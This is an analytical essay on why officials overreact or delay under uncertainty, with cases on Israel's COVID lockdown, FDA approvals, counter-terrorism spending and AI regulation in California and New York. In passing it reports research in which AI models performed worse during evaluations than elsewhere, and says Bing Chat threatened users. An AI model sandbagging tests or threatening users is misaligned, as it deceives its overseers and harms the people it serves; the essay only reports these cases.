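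On 9 March, when Israel had 44 confirmed cases, the government ordered everyone arriving from abroad to quarantine at home. It closed schools on 14 March, six days before the first death. On 25 March, after five deaths, it banned people from going more than 100 metres from home except to buy food and medicine. The shutdown left at most 15 per cent of the workforce active. The health ministry had predicted 10,000 deaths, and by the end of May the country had recorded 285.

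Maor interprets the shutdown as protection against later accusations of underreaction. The shutdown also benefited Netanyahu politically. His approval rating reached 60 per cent, he formed a unity government, and court closures delayed his trial.

Netanyahu did not activate the national pandemic plan, which would have put an agency under a political rival in charge of the crisis. The government also classified the transcripts of its cabinet discussions on COVID-19 for 30 years. The secrecy is better evidence of blame avoidance than the shutdown, because a leader who sincerely feared 10,000 deaths might also have closed the country but would have had less reason to hide the discussions.

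The low death toll does not prove that the shutdown was excessive, because the shutdown may have kept deaths low. Maor gives a clearer example of overreaction, the national curfew at Passover, which the government imposed although infection data supported measures aimed at particular towns. He also identifies a deliberate underreaction by the same government, which for a time exempted travellers from the United States from a quarantine that applied to arrivals from Europe. The exempted travellers included infected ultra-Orthodox passengers from the New York area, and ultra-Orthodox parties belonged to the governing coalition.

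Maor accepts that Israel's circumstances were too unusual to support conclusions about other countries, and that researchers still need to test whether politicians act aggressively early in a crisis to avoid blame. Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, studied the response to COVID-19 in three countries and argue instead that fear spread among decision-makers and that governments copied one another. A leader might order the same lockdown out of fear or to avoid blame.

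Murray, Parker and Wong (2020) compared countries and found that national policies were 34 per cent looser when the president or prime minister faced an election within three months of the initial outbreak, and 23 per cent looser when the election was within six months. If leaders had mainly feared being blamed for doing too little, those about to face voters should have imposed stricter measures. In the United States, a governor's party explained more of the difference between states than election timing did.

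Upcoming elections pushed governments in different directions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Grechyna (2023), in *Elections and Policies*, followed 178 countries, 54 of which held elections in the pandemic's first year. Governments gradually eased restrictions as an election approached, but mainly in countries that were poorer, less democratic or low in social trust. Easing could also have been good policy in poorer countries, whose younger populations had less to gain from a strict lockdown. In contrast, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2022), in *The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in US States*, concluded that governors' career concerns mattered, and by Grechyna's account they found stricter policies where elections were closer.

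### Drug approval and the default

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the agency approves a harmful drug, journalists can find the victims and report how they died, but when it delays a good drug, patients die of their disease and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the agency. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2015) says these patients are buried in an "invisible graveyard". A regulator who fears blame therefore has a reason to ask for another trial.

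The minister who wants better gauge readings also asks for more proof, but that delay leaves the city exposed to the danger the engineers are studying. The regulator's delay protects the public from the drug under study, though it leaves patients exposed to their disease.

The difference comes from the default, meaning what happens until somebody decides. An existing dam keeps holding water, while a new drug stays off the market. If the law instead allowed a new reservoir to fill only after the minister had certified the dam as safe, the reservoir would stay empty while the gauge readings were in doubt. A minister who asked for better evidence would then be protecting the city but leaving the farmers without the reservoir's water.

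Whether asking for more proof guards against a danger or delays dealing with it depends on the default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. That default can change over time. Once the FDA has approved a drug, it stays on sale unless somebody acts, so an official who waits for stronger proof of side effects leaves patients exposed to them.

### Whether the FDA is too cautious

Whether the FDA demands too much evidence depends on the harm done by approving ineffective drugs and by rejecting effective ones, so the incentive Tabarrok describes does not show that it does. In a standard trial design, an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, and a drug that works as well as its makers hope has an 80 per cent chance. If companies tested 1,000 drugs of each kind, 25 ineffective drugs would pass and 200 effective ones would fail. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how dangerous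 the drugs are and how sick the patients are.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used data on the US burden of disease to estimate those harms. They counted both the patients in a trial and those affected by its result, and calculated which trial design would do the least harm on average. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best design would give an ineffective drug a 27.9 per cent chance of passing. The figure was 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer.

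By this estimate, the usual 2.5 per cent is far too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. Fear of blame is one possible reason. Another is that regulators kept a convention that suits some diseases badly, since Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the standard figures to other industries, particularly manufacturing.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs worked had slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, according to the opinion article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*. Critics who judge the FDA only by the harm from approved drugs would miss such a delay. But Congress passed the law, so it is weak evidence about the fears of the officials who apply it.

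*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of the FDA. Some suggest that the regulator is cautious. In a study covering 2010 to 2015, 81 per cent of the disagreements between the FDA and its outside advisers arose when the agency declined to approve a product the advisers had supported. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the agency's caution partly to concern for its reputation.

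Other studies suggest that the FDA is not always cautious. A study of 409 advisory meetings from 2010 to 2021 found that the agency approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, particularly after they had voted against approval. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite its advisers' substantial concerns about safety and effectiveness. Interviews with 13 senior regulators also indicated that the FDA is more willing to take risks than its European counterpart.

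Some delays had little to do with caution. One study found that drug approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the agency added, which suggests that approvals were slow partly because reviewers had too much work. Forrest and colleagues also warn that the evidence is thin, and more than half of the studies came from two research programmes.

Carpenter found that the regulator reviewed drugs faster when the disease attracted more press coverage or had wealthier patient groups. He uses AIDS to show how campaigners can make delay more politically damaging. When patients waiting for a drug speak to reporters, the public can see whom the delay harms. The same fear of blame could then lead the regulator to approve a drug too soon.

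The FDA has been accused of being both too cautious and too lax. In *Andy's Take* (FDA, 2008), the agency's commissioner responded to claims that fear of criticism was making it slow to approve products. In *Is FDA Too Lax With its Drug Approval Standards?*, Brennan (2019) reported senior officials defending the agency against claims that its standards had become too low. The agency could be too strict with some drugs and too lax with others, so complaints from both sides do not show that it has struck the right balance.

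Clearer rules might reduce the effect of fear on regulators' decisions. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on trials that use Bayesian methods, which estimate the probability that a drug works. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists explicit decision criteria among the benefits of these methods. A regulator who states in advance how probable a benefit must be will find it harder to raise the standard later out of fear, or to lower it under pressure.

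### Counter-terrorism after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent heavily on domestic security. An official who proposed to end a security check risked being blamed for the next attack, while keeping the check took a little money or time from each of millions of taxpayers and travellers.

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States was spending about 75 billion dollars a year more on homeland security than before the September 11 attacks. They assumed that the extra measures removed 45 per cent of the risk. On that assumption, the extra spending would be worthwhile only if, without it, the country would have suffered at least 1,667 successful attacks a year, each doing 100 million dollars of damage.

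They did not consider every measure wasteful. In earlier work they had estimated that strengthening cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for putting armed marshals on flights.

Critics of such calculations object that terrorists adapt to defences, so attacks may be rare because the defences work. The result also depends heavily on the worst case. If a nuclear attack on a city would cost 5 trillion dollars, security measures that cut its probability by 1.5 percentage points a year would justify the whole 75 billion. But nobody can measure so small a change, and defenders of almost any programme could claim that it had achieved one.

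Even if much of the spending was excessive, fear of blame is only one explanation. Security agencies and contractors gained from larger budgets, and many frightened voters wanted more protection. Still, the case fits poorly with the idea that officials insist on proof before acting, since hardly anyone in office stood to gain by asking for proof that a particular check was necessary.

### A response in proportion to the political threat

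In *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, Daugbjerg and McConnell argue that Maor's approach pays too little attention to politics. They distinguish threats to a government programme from threats to the politicians themselves, and consider how politicians perceive each. A response that is out of proportion to the policy problem may be in proportion to the political one.

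Suppose engineers put the chance of the dam collapsing at 1 per cent, below the 2 per cent benchmark, but a similar dam has just failed abroad. Polls suggest the minister will lose the next election unless work begins at once. Reinforcing the dam would be an overreaction to the danger, but the minister could choose it without panicking or misreading the report, because it is a proportionate response to the polls.

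This explains the decision but doesn't make it good policy, because the public still pays 1 billion dollars to avert an expected loss of 500 million. The explanation can also become circular. If we infer from a large response that the political threat was large, no response could count as disproportionate. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure the threat separately, for example from polls or the size of a leader's majority.

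Whether a policy is proportionate to the problem is also hard to measure. *Disproportionate policy response* suggests asking people whether they find the policy proportionate, calculating its costs and benefits, or comparing its results with standards set by experts. These methods could easily give different answers about the same lockdown. Meyer adds in *Theorising Over- and Under-Reaction in International Public Policy* that hindsight often distorts the choice of cases, and that research on intelligence and foreign policy has concentrated on underreaction. A long list of ignored warnings therefore cannot show that governments usually do too little.

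### What tips the balance

A recent, vivid disaster should make officials more afraid of failing to prevent the next one. Security spending after 2001 and California's flood defences after Hurricane Katrina both fit this prediction. The pattern has reasonable support, but the motive is less certain. Governments may spend more after a disaster because they have learned something about the risk, rather than because they fear blame.

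An identifiable victim can make officials wary of acting, as when a vaccine injures someone, or wary of waiting, as when a patient pleads for a drug. Carpenter's findings on press coverage and patient groups offer some support for this, but they are correlations, and the diseases that attract the most attention may also be the ones for which faster review does the most good.

A specific warning on record may make officials more likely to act, though this is conjecture. The 1976 swine flu memorandum seems to have had this effect, but researchers cannot easily count the warnings that officials kept off paper. To test the idea, a study would need to compare similar threats that reached officials in different forms.

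Weaver's theory predicts that officials are more likely to wait when the costs of acting fall on a small, organised group, and more likely to act when those costs are spread thinly. Asbestos fits the first pattern and airport security the second, but lobbying could explain both cases just as well as fear of blame does.

The default most clearly affects the consequences of waiting, because it determines which danger continues in the meantime. Its effect on officials' choices is less certain. The politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' experiments preferred existing policy little more than citizens did, and the FDA has approved drugs against its advisers' recommendations, even though the default would have let it wait.

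Nobody has established how much each condition matters when they conflict, for example when a minister faces both organised farmers and a signed warning.

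## When waiting for more evidence is justified

An official who postpones a costly precaution until the evidence improves may be serving the public or avoiding blame, and observers can easily mistake one for the other. The public gains from a delay only if the evidence arrives in time and could change the decision. The official may gain even if the evidence never arrives, because an unfinished study still provides an excuse for not acting. A calculation for the minister's dam shows how much the public can gain by waiting. The same reasoning helps explain a dispute over whether governments should regulate AI before they have firm evidence of harm.

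### What waiting is worth

Reinforcing the dam above the large city would cost 1 billion dollars, and a collapse would cost 50 billion. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rock is moving, in which case the dam will eventually collapse unless the minister reinforces it. Nobody can recover the money once the work is done. For 20 million dollars, engineers can drill into the foundation and find out for certain within six months whether the rock is moving. If it is, the dam has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing before they finish.

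Reinforcing the dam now costs 1,000 million dollars. Waiting for the result has three costs:

- The drilling costs 20 million.
- There is a 0.5 per cent chance (5 per cent of 10 per cent) that the rock is moving and the dam collapses first, which is an average loss of 250 million.
- There is a 4.5 per cent chance that the rock is moving and the dam is still standing when the result arrives. Reinforcing it then costs 45 million on average.

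The total is 315 million, so waiting saves the public 685 million on average. The minister should therefore wait, even though 5 per cent is well above the 2 per cent benchmark. That benchmark is for a choice between acting now and never acting, whereas the minister can also decide later.

More generally, let q be the chance that a real threat does its harm before the result arrives, and let T be the cost of the test. If the test is perfectly accurate, waiting is better when

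T + p × q × L + p × (1 − q) × C < C.

The table shows how the answer changes when one feature of the example changes. Costs are averages in millions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Reinforce now | Wait for the result | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 315 | Wait |
| A dam on moving rock has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing first | 1,000 | 1,295 | Reinforce |
| The chance that the rock is moving is 20 per cent | 1,000 | 1,200 | Reinforce |
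| Drilling detects moving rock only half the time | 1,000 | 1,265 | Reinforce |

With the original figures, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of an early collapse exceeds about 38 per cent. A stronger warning is also a reason to act at once, mainly because it raises the estimated chance of a collapse during the drilling.

Poor drilling makes waiting pointless for a different reason. If drilling misses half of all moving foundations, a reassuring result still leaves about a 2.3 per cent chance that the rock is moving. That is above the benchmark, so the minister would reinforce the dam whatever the engineers found.

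*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, has a similar condition. A firm gains by waiting because it can see how the technology develops before deciding whether to pay for it, so waiting has this value only if a real decision will follow. A minister who would never reinforce the dam can use the drilling only as an excuse.

The minister may also have a better option than reinforcing the dam or waiting. Suppose that lowering the water for six months would cost 100 million and rule out an early collapse. The minister could lower the water, drill, and reinforce the dam only if the rock proved to be moving. This would cost 170 million on average, less than any other option. When a cheap, temporary precaution is available, uncertainty is a reason to take it and postpone the expensive work.

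The chance that harm will occur before more evidence arrives is often the hardest figure to estimate, so ministers can assume a value that supports their preference for waiting or acting.

### Telling an honest delay from an excuse

If more evidence would help the public, officials should be willing to pay for it. In the original example, the drilling would be worth up to $705 million. A minister who calls better evidence essential but refuses to spend $20 million on it is not acting as if it mattered. When a company holds the evidence, officials should be willing to make the company disclose it. They must also use what they find, unlike the US Navy, which X-rayed its shipyard workers but kept the results from them.

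Officials can also say in advance what evidence would be enough for them to act. The minister could promise to reinforce the dam if, after the drilling, there is still more than a 2 per cent chance that the rock is moving. A minister who asks only for "proof" can reject any result as inconclusive. Officials who act early should say what would make them stop, which those in charge of the 1976 swine flu programme failed to do.

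The deadline for a decision should depend on how urgent the danger is. If a dam on moving rock has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing every six months, it is just worth waiting for drilling that takes two years, but not for drilling that takes two and a half. A minister who sets no deadline cannot have weighed the delay against the danger, and one who keeps extending it should explain why the danger has become less urgent.

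Even after the evidence meets the standard, an official may find a new reason to wait, such as doubts about the drilling equipment. These doubts may be sincere, but they are more convincing if the official raised them before seeing the result.

An official may also have weaker reasons to act by the time the evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that a regulator can lose the incentive to carry out its own policy as a technology spreads. They therefore look for "time-consistent" policies, meaning that the regulator would never later have a clearly better alternative. A minister's promise to empty the reservoir if the readings worsen might fail this test, because by then thousands more farmers could depend on the water.

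These signs can mislead in both directions. A cynical minister can fund a cheap study and set a date that falls after the next election. An honest minister may have good reason not to publish the exact trigger for action, because people with an interest in the result could try to stay just below it. AI raises a similar problem, since Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which AI models performed worse during evaluations than in other contexts.

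### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting for conclusive evidence. The dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the systems' effects. It is worst for the risks that scientists understand least.

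The minister could count on a clear answer from the drilling. Tests of AI systems are much less reliable. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In another study, models that had scored well still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

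Evidence about AI can also go out of date quickly. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if somebody will produce it and show it to the government. A government cannot assume this will happen, because the companies hold much of the evidence, such as what data they used and what went wrong during development, and they often have commercial reasons to keep it private.

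### The case against demanding proof first

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in response to people who wanted AI policy to rest on stronger evidence. Members of Congress had objected to a California bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

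Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users, but the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. They can detect a model that insults an ethnic group more easily than one that describes its members in subtly different words.

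A record without accidents can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues, those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. This problem matters most when the danger is a single large disaster. Nine safe flights are good evidence that a shuttle does not usually explode, but they cannot rule out a one-in-twenty chance of an explosion on each flight, because a shuttle with that risk would still complete nine flights safely about 63 per cent of the time.

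Industries have exploited uncertainty of this kind. Casper and colleagues present three similar statements about the need for more evidence, taken from 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter about the California bill. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

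The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but an honest sceptic could have used the same words. Green's "always" is also too strong, since the minister in the first example is right to wait for the drilling. Casper and colleagues complain more specifically that the 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors did not disclose that five of its authors had ties to industry. Bommasani and his co-authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

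Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of AI regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a large model or report serious incidents. Limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

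Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for rules that would produce evidence about AI risks, including internal and independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a system after its release, and protection for employees who report violations. Without legal requirements, companies have an incentive not to write dangers down. The paper cites legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help someone suing the company.

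Developers may object that these rules are a burden, or that the information they disclose will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that several leading companies have already promised to take some of the same steps. They add that if disclosures persuade a democracy to regulate further, it will have acted on evidence. The second answer is strong, but the first is weaker for small companies. They have made no such promises, and although registering a model costs little, an independent assessment may be expensive for them.

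### The case for tying rules to evidence

The 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors set its high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, which is close to what the dam example recommends. A government needs more evidence before adopting a measure that is costly and hard to undo than before adopting a cheap, temporary one or paying for a test. Although the two groups criticize each other, Casper and colleagues accept much the same principle when they allow that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules.

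The best recent argument against slowing AI down at all comes from the economist Joshua Gans. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, he shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators find out which harms matter. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, delay postpones the evidence. Faster adoption then tends to be better, because regulators can find harms and respond to them sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it later.

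The medical models that passed their tests and then gave unsafe answers fit this argument, because some of their faults appeared only in use. A rule that kept such models out of hospitals until somebody proved them safe might prevent anyone from collecting that proof. If the rule were mistaken, it could last a long time because nobody would see the benefits it had prevented.

Gans's argument is weaker when a decision cannot be reversed. A hospital can stop using a faulty model, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them. Learning through use also makes little sense for a harm as large as an engineered epidemic. The argument is therefore strongest for frequent, moderate harms and weakest for the catastrophes that worry many supporters of early regulation.

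Economists who assume that society learns over time reach a different conclusion. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that can learn about a technology by expanding it, which risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. They show that a regulator can protect the public against the worst cases by limiting how far the firm may expand in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. An engineer might fill a new reservoir the same way, a metre at a time, checking for leaks before adding more water.

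The limit works in the model because the firm cares less than the public about harm, or gains more from success, and so tends to expand too fast. If it still expands more slowly than the law allows, the public benefits from its caution. The result would be less reassuring if firms were more cautious than the public would like. It also doesn't establish how high the limit should be in practice, or who should set it.

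In 2023 many public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by building them. Their point about learning is fair, but their point about harm is weaker, partly because a good outcome does not prove that a risk was small. The claim that there has been no significant harm is also open to dispute, since Bengio and colleagues document the use of AI in fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks.

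In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Someone who dies in a crash that a self-driving car would have avoided is as hard to identify as a patient who dies waiting for a new drug.

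Kapoor and colleagues want societies to become more resilient to whatever harm AI causes. Some steps toward this are useful even if a particular warning proves false, just as an evacuation plan for a city below a dam would help in an ordinary flood even if the dam never failed. They also plan to produce evidence by regularly testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

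Early rules can also fail because the technology changes. Some governments decide which AI models to regulate by the amount of computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which may make training compute a less reliable guide to danger. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as the only practical measure until governments can evaluate risks directly. A poorly chosen threshold could do much more damage if it triggers a ban than if it only triggers registration, which adds some paperwork.

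### California's answer

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the California bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did not argue for or against any particular law. It says that "policymaking must often occur under uncertainty" and that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to know that it would do great harm. It counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred, which is a broader view than the veto might suggest.

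Bommasani and colleagues also warn that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Their example is the early internet, which its designers built for a small community whose members trusted one another. By the 1970s researchers were warning about poor security, and in 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. By the time businesses and the public depended on the internet, its basic weaknesses were hard to remove.

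Climate change illustrates the cost of waiting. The Stern Review, a report for the British government, estimated that inaction could eventually cost 5 per cent of GDP a year, or up to 20 per cent if wider risks were counted. It put the cost of reducing emissions at about 1 per cent. Reductions that prevented all of the damage would be worthwhile even if the lower estimate had only a one-in-five chance of being right.

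They write that the costs of inaction on AI are "extremely high" if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but they do not know whether those people are right. They recommend an approach they call "trust but verify", in which developers would publish more about their safety practices, independent researchers would check the developers' claims, and companies would report harm that occurred after release. Most of these measures are process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense.

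The nuclear comparison is imperfect because physicists had a well-tested theory of how a bomb would work, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict what a new AI model will be able to do. Climate models also had a good record, with projections by ExxonMobil's own researchers proving 63 to 83 per cent accurate, but forecasts of disasters caused by AI have no such record.

The choice of cases also favours early action. Tobacco, climate change and internet security were all real dangers, as were the hazards that led to seat belts and building codes. The cases include no false alarms like the swine flu programme of 1976. A government that studied only warnings that proved right would conclude that it should nearly always act early. The internet example can also support waiting, because a badly designed early rule may be as hard to remove as a badly designed network.

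### Where the two sides disagree

Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor all helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so they probably agree broadly about the dilemma. Each has also called for more evidence. They still disagree on what to do about costly rules while that evidence is missing.

Part of the disagreement is about how much harm each kind of error would do. People who think that AI could cause a catastrophe are willing to act on a small probability, as the minister is. People who expect large benefits see more to lose from delay. Neither side can settle the matter by calculation, because nobody knows the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that estimates of the danger from highly advanced AI are not meaningful, since there are no past cases to check them against. If they are right, governments cannot use such estimates to justify strict rules or to show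 that the danger is too small to warrant any.

The two sides also differ over how fast harm could arrive. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to take much longer to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. If the comparison holds, governments will have time to watch for harm and correct their mistakes. This argument is more convincing for AI's effects on jobs or medicine than for deliberate attacks, because a small group using AI to make a biological weapon would not need other organisations to adopt AI first.

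Finally, the 2023 letter and Casado disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The letter said that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", so developers must wait while the effects are uncertain. Casado would instead have governments wait until they understand the marginal risk before they depart from existing rules. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend it too. But if each new model is compared only with the one before it, many small increases could add up to a large danger without triggering a rule.

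Lawyers distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. Governments could divide the burden in the same way. They could require developers, who know most about their systems, to test them and disclose the results, while the government would still have to justify a ban. Casper and colleagues' process rules would do roughly this, and the division is compatible with the high standard that Bommasani and colleagues set for committal policy. An official who rejects a ban because the evidence is too weak is much harder to defend if they also oppose an inexpensive rule that would produce better evidence.

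## How governments have responded to warnings about AI

By 2026, governments had many expert warnings about AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks, including 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or developing weapons.

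If that estimate is right, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth about 1 billion dollars, even for a catastrophe at the bottom of the scale. But Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. An official could therefore doubt them in good faith.

Since 2023, governments have responded mainly with voluntary agreements, testing institutes and laws that make companies disclose information. Fear of blame may have kept them from going further, but there are several other possible reasons.

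### What each explanation predicts

If fear of blame makes officials wait, we would expect them to act more readily after a visible incident than after an ambiguous test result. We would also expect them to impose reporting requirements on companies before binding limits, leave hard choices to reviews and agencies, and delay the most demanding duties. The table compares these predictions with those of five rival explanations.

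| Explanation | What officials should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Wait for visible incidents, prefer reporting duties, delegate, start duties late | They openly take responsibility for blocking popular rules |
| Industry money | Weaken rules that companies oppose, most of all where the industry is large | They pass strict rules despite heavy spending |
| Belief in innovation | Defend light rules openly and keep defending them when polls turn | They drop the belief as soon as it becomes unpopular |
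| Competition with China | Resist limits in national government more than in states | States give way just as often |
| Lack of expertise | Appoint experts and follow their advice | They ignore the advice |
| Real uncertainty | Pay for evidence and tighten rules as it gets stronger | The evidence gets stronger and they do nothing |

Most of these explanations predict that reporting duties will come before binding limits, because reporting costs companies less, slows innovation less, and gives uncertain officials information they lack. The fact that reporting laws came first is therefore weak evidence of anyone's motive. It is more useful to look at which officials acted, what had just happened, and what they risked by acting.

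### California's veto

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill's supporters included Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

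Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models might become just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too strict because it held a large model's most basic functions to the same standards as its use in risky settings. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but added that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

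The objection about smaller models does not seem to have been decisive. It was a reason to widen the bill, but the law Newsom signed a year later also puts its main duties on large developers.

Newsom spoke more openly about the economy in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted him telling a technology conference that he wanted to maintain California's "dominance" and innovation, but also felt responsible for addressing extreme risks. He said the decision on the bill depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was.

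Facebook and Google spent nearly 800,000 dollars lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over 100,000 dollars to Governor Newsom's campaign to defeat a recall. But he did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he also signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children on social media, although the industry's trade groups had opposed it.

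In the month before the veto, Newsom also signed more than a dozen bills on what he called specific, known risks from AI. Several dealt with deepfakes, after Musk had shared a doctored video of Kamala Harris. Newsom regulated harms that voters could see and vetoed a bill about a harm that had not happened. A governor who feared blame would have made these choices, but so would one who sincerely wanted evidence first.

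On balance, Newsom's veto is more consistent with belief in innovation than with fear of blame. He made the decision himself, defended it openly, and wrote that waiting for a catastrophe was unacceptable. If a disaster had followed, his critics would have quoted that line against him. He had some protection, however, because he announced the same day that leading experts would help the state design better rules.

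### The expert group and SB 53

The experts published their final report in June 2025, and on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they apply safety standards and best practices. It also lets companies and the public report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, protects employees who disclose major dangers, and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties from companies that break it.

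This review did more than delay action. It took about nine months, whereas British public inquiries usually take years, and the governor acted on it within four months of its completion. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the experts' report a "roadmap", and three of its leading authors said the law moved towards the principles they had recommended. The explanations based on expertise and uncertainty predict that a governor will appoint experts and then follow their advice, as Newsom did.

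Industry influence better explains what SB 53 left out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved from liability towards transparency after SB 1047, partly because of the controversy over that bill. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, reports that California's legislators changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers. SB 53 also doesn't specify what evidence would justify binding limits, although it requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

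Newsom is a poor case for testing whether officials act differently when they cannot seek re-election. Term limits barred him from a third term as governor, but commentators already treat him as a possible presidential candidate in 2028, so he still has reason to worry about voters.

California has since returned to stricter measures. In November 2026 it proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Officials may have been reacting to the visible incidents AI systems had caused by then, or to new evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

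### New York's rewritten law

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators rewrote it. According to City & State, she opened the talks with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators won back only a few stronger terms.

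According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the negotiations removed the ban and changed the law to cover frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, instead of those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

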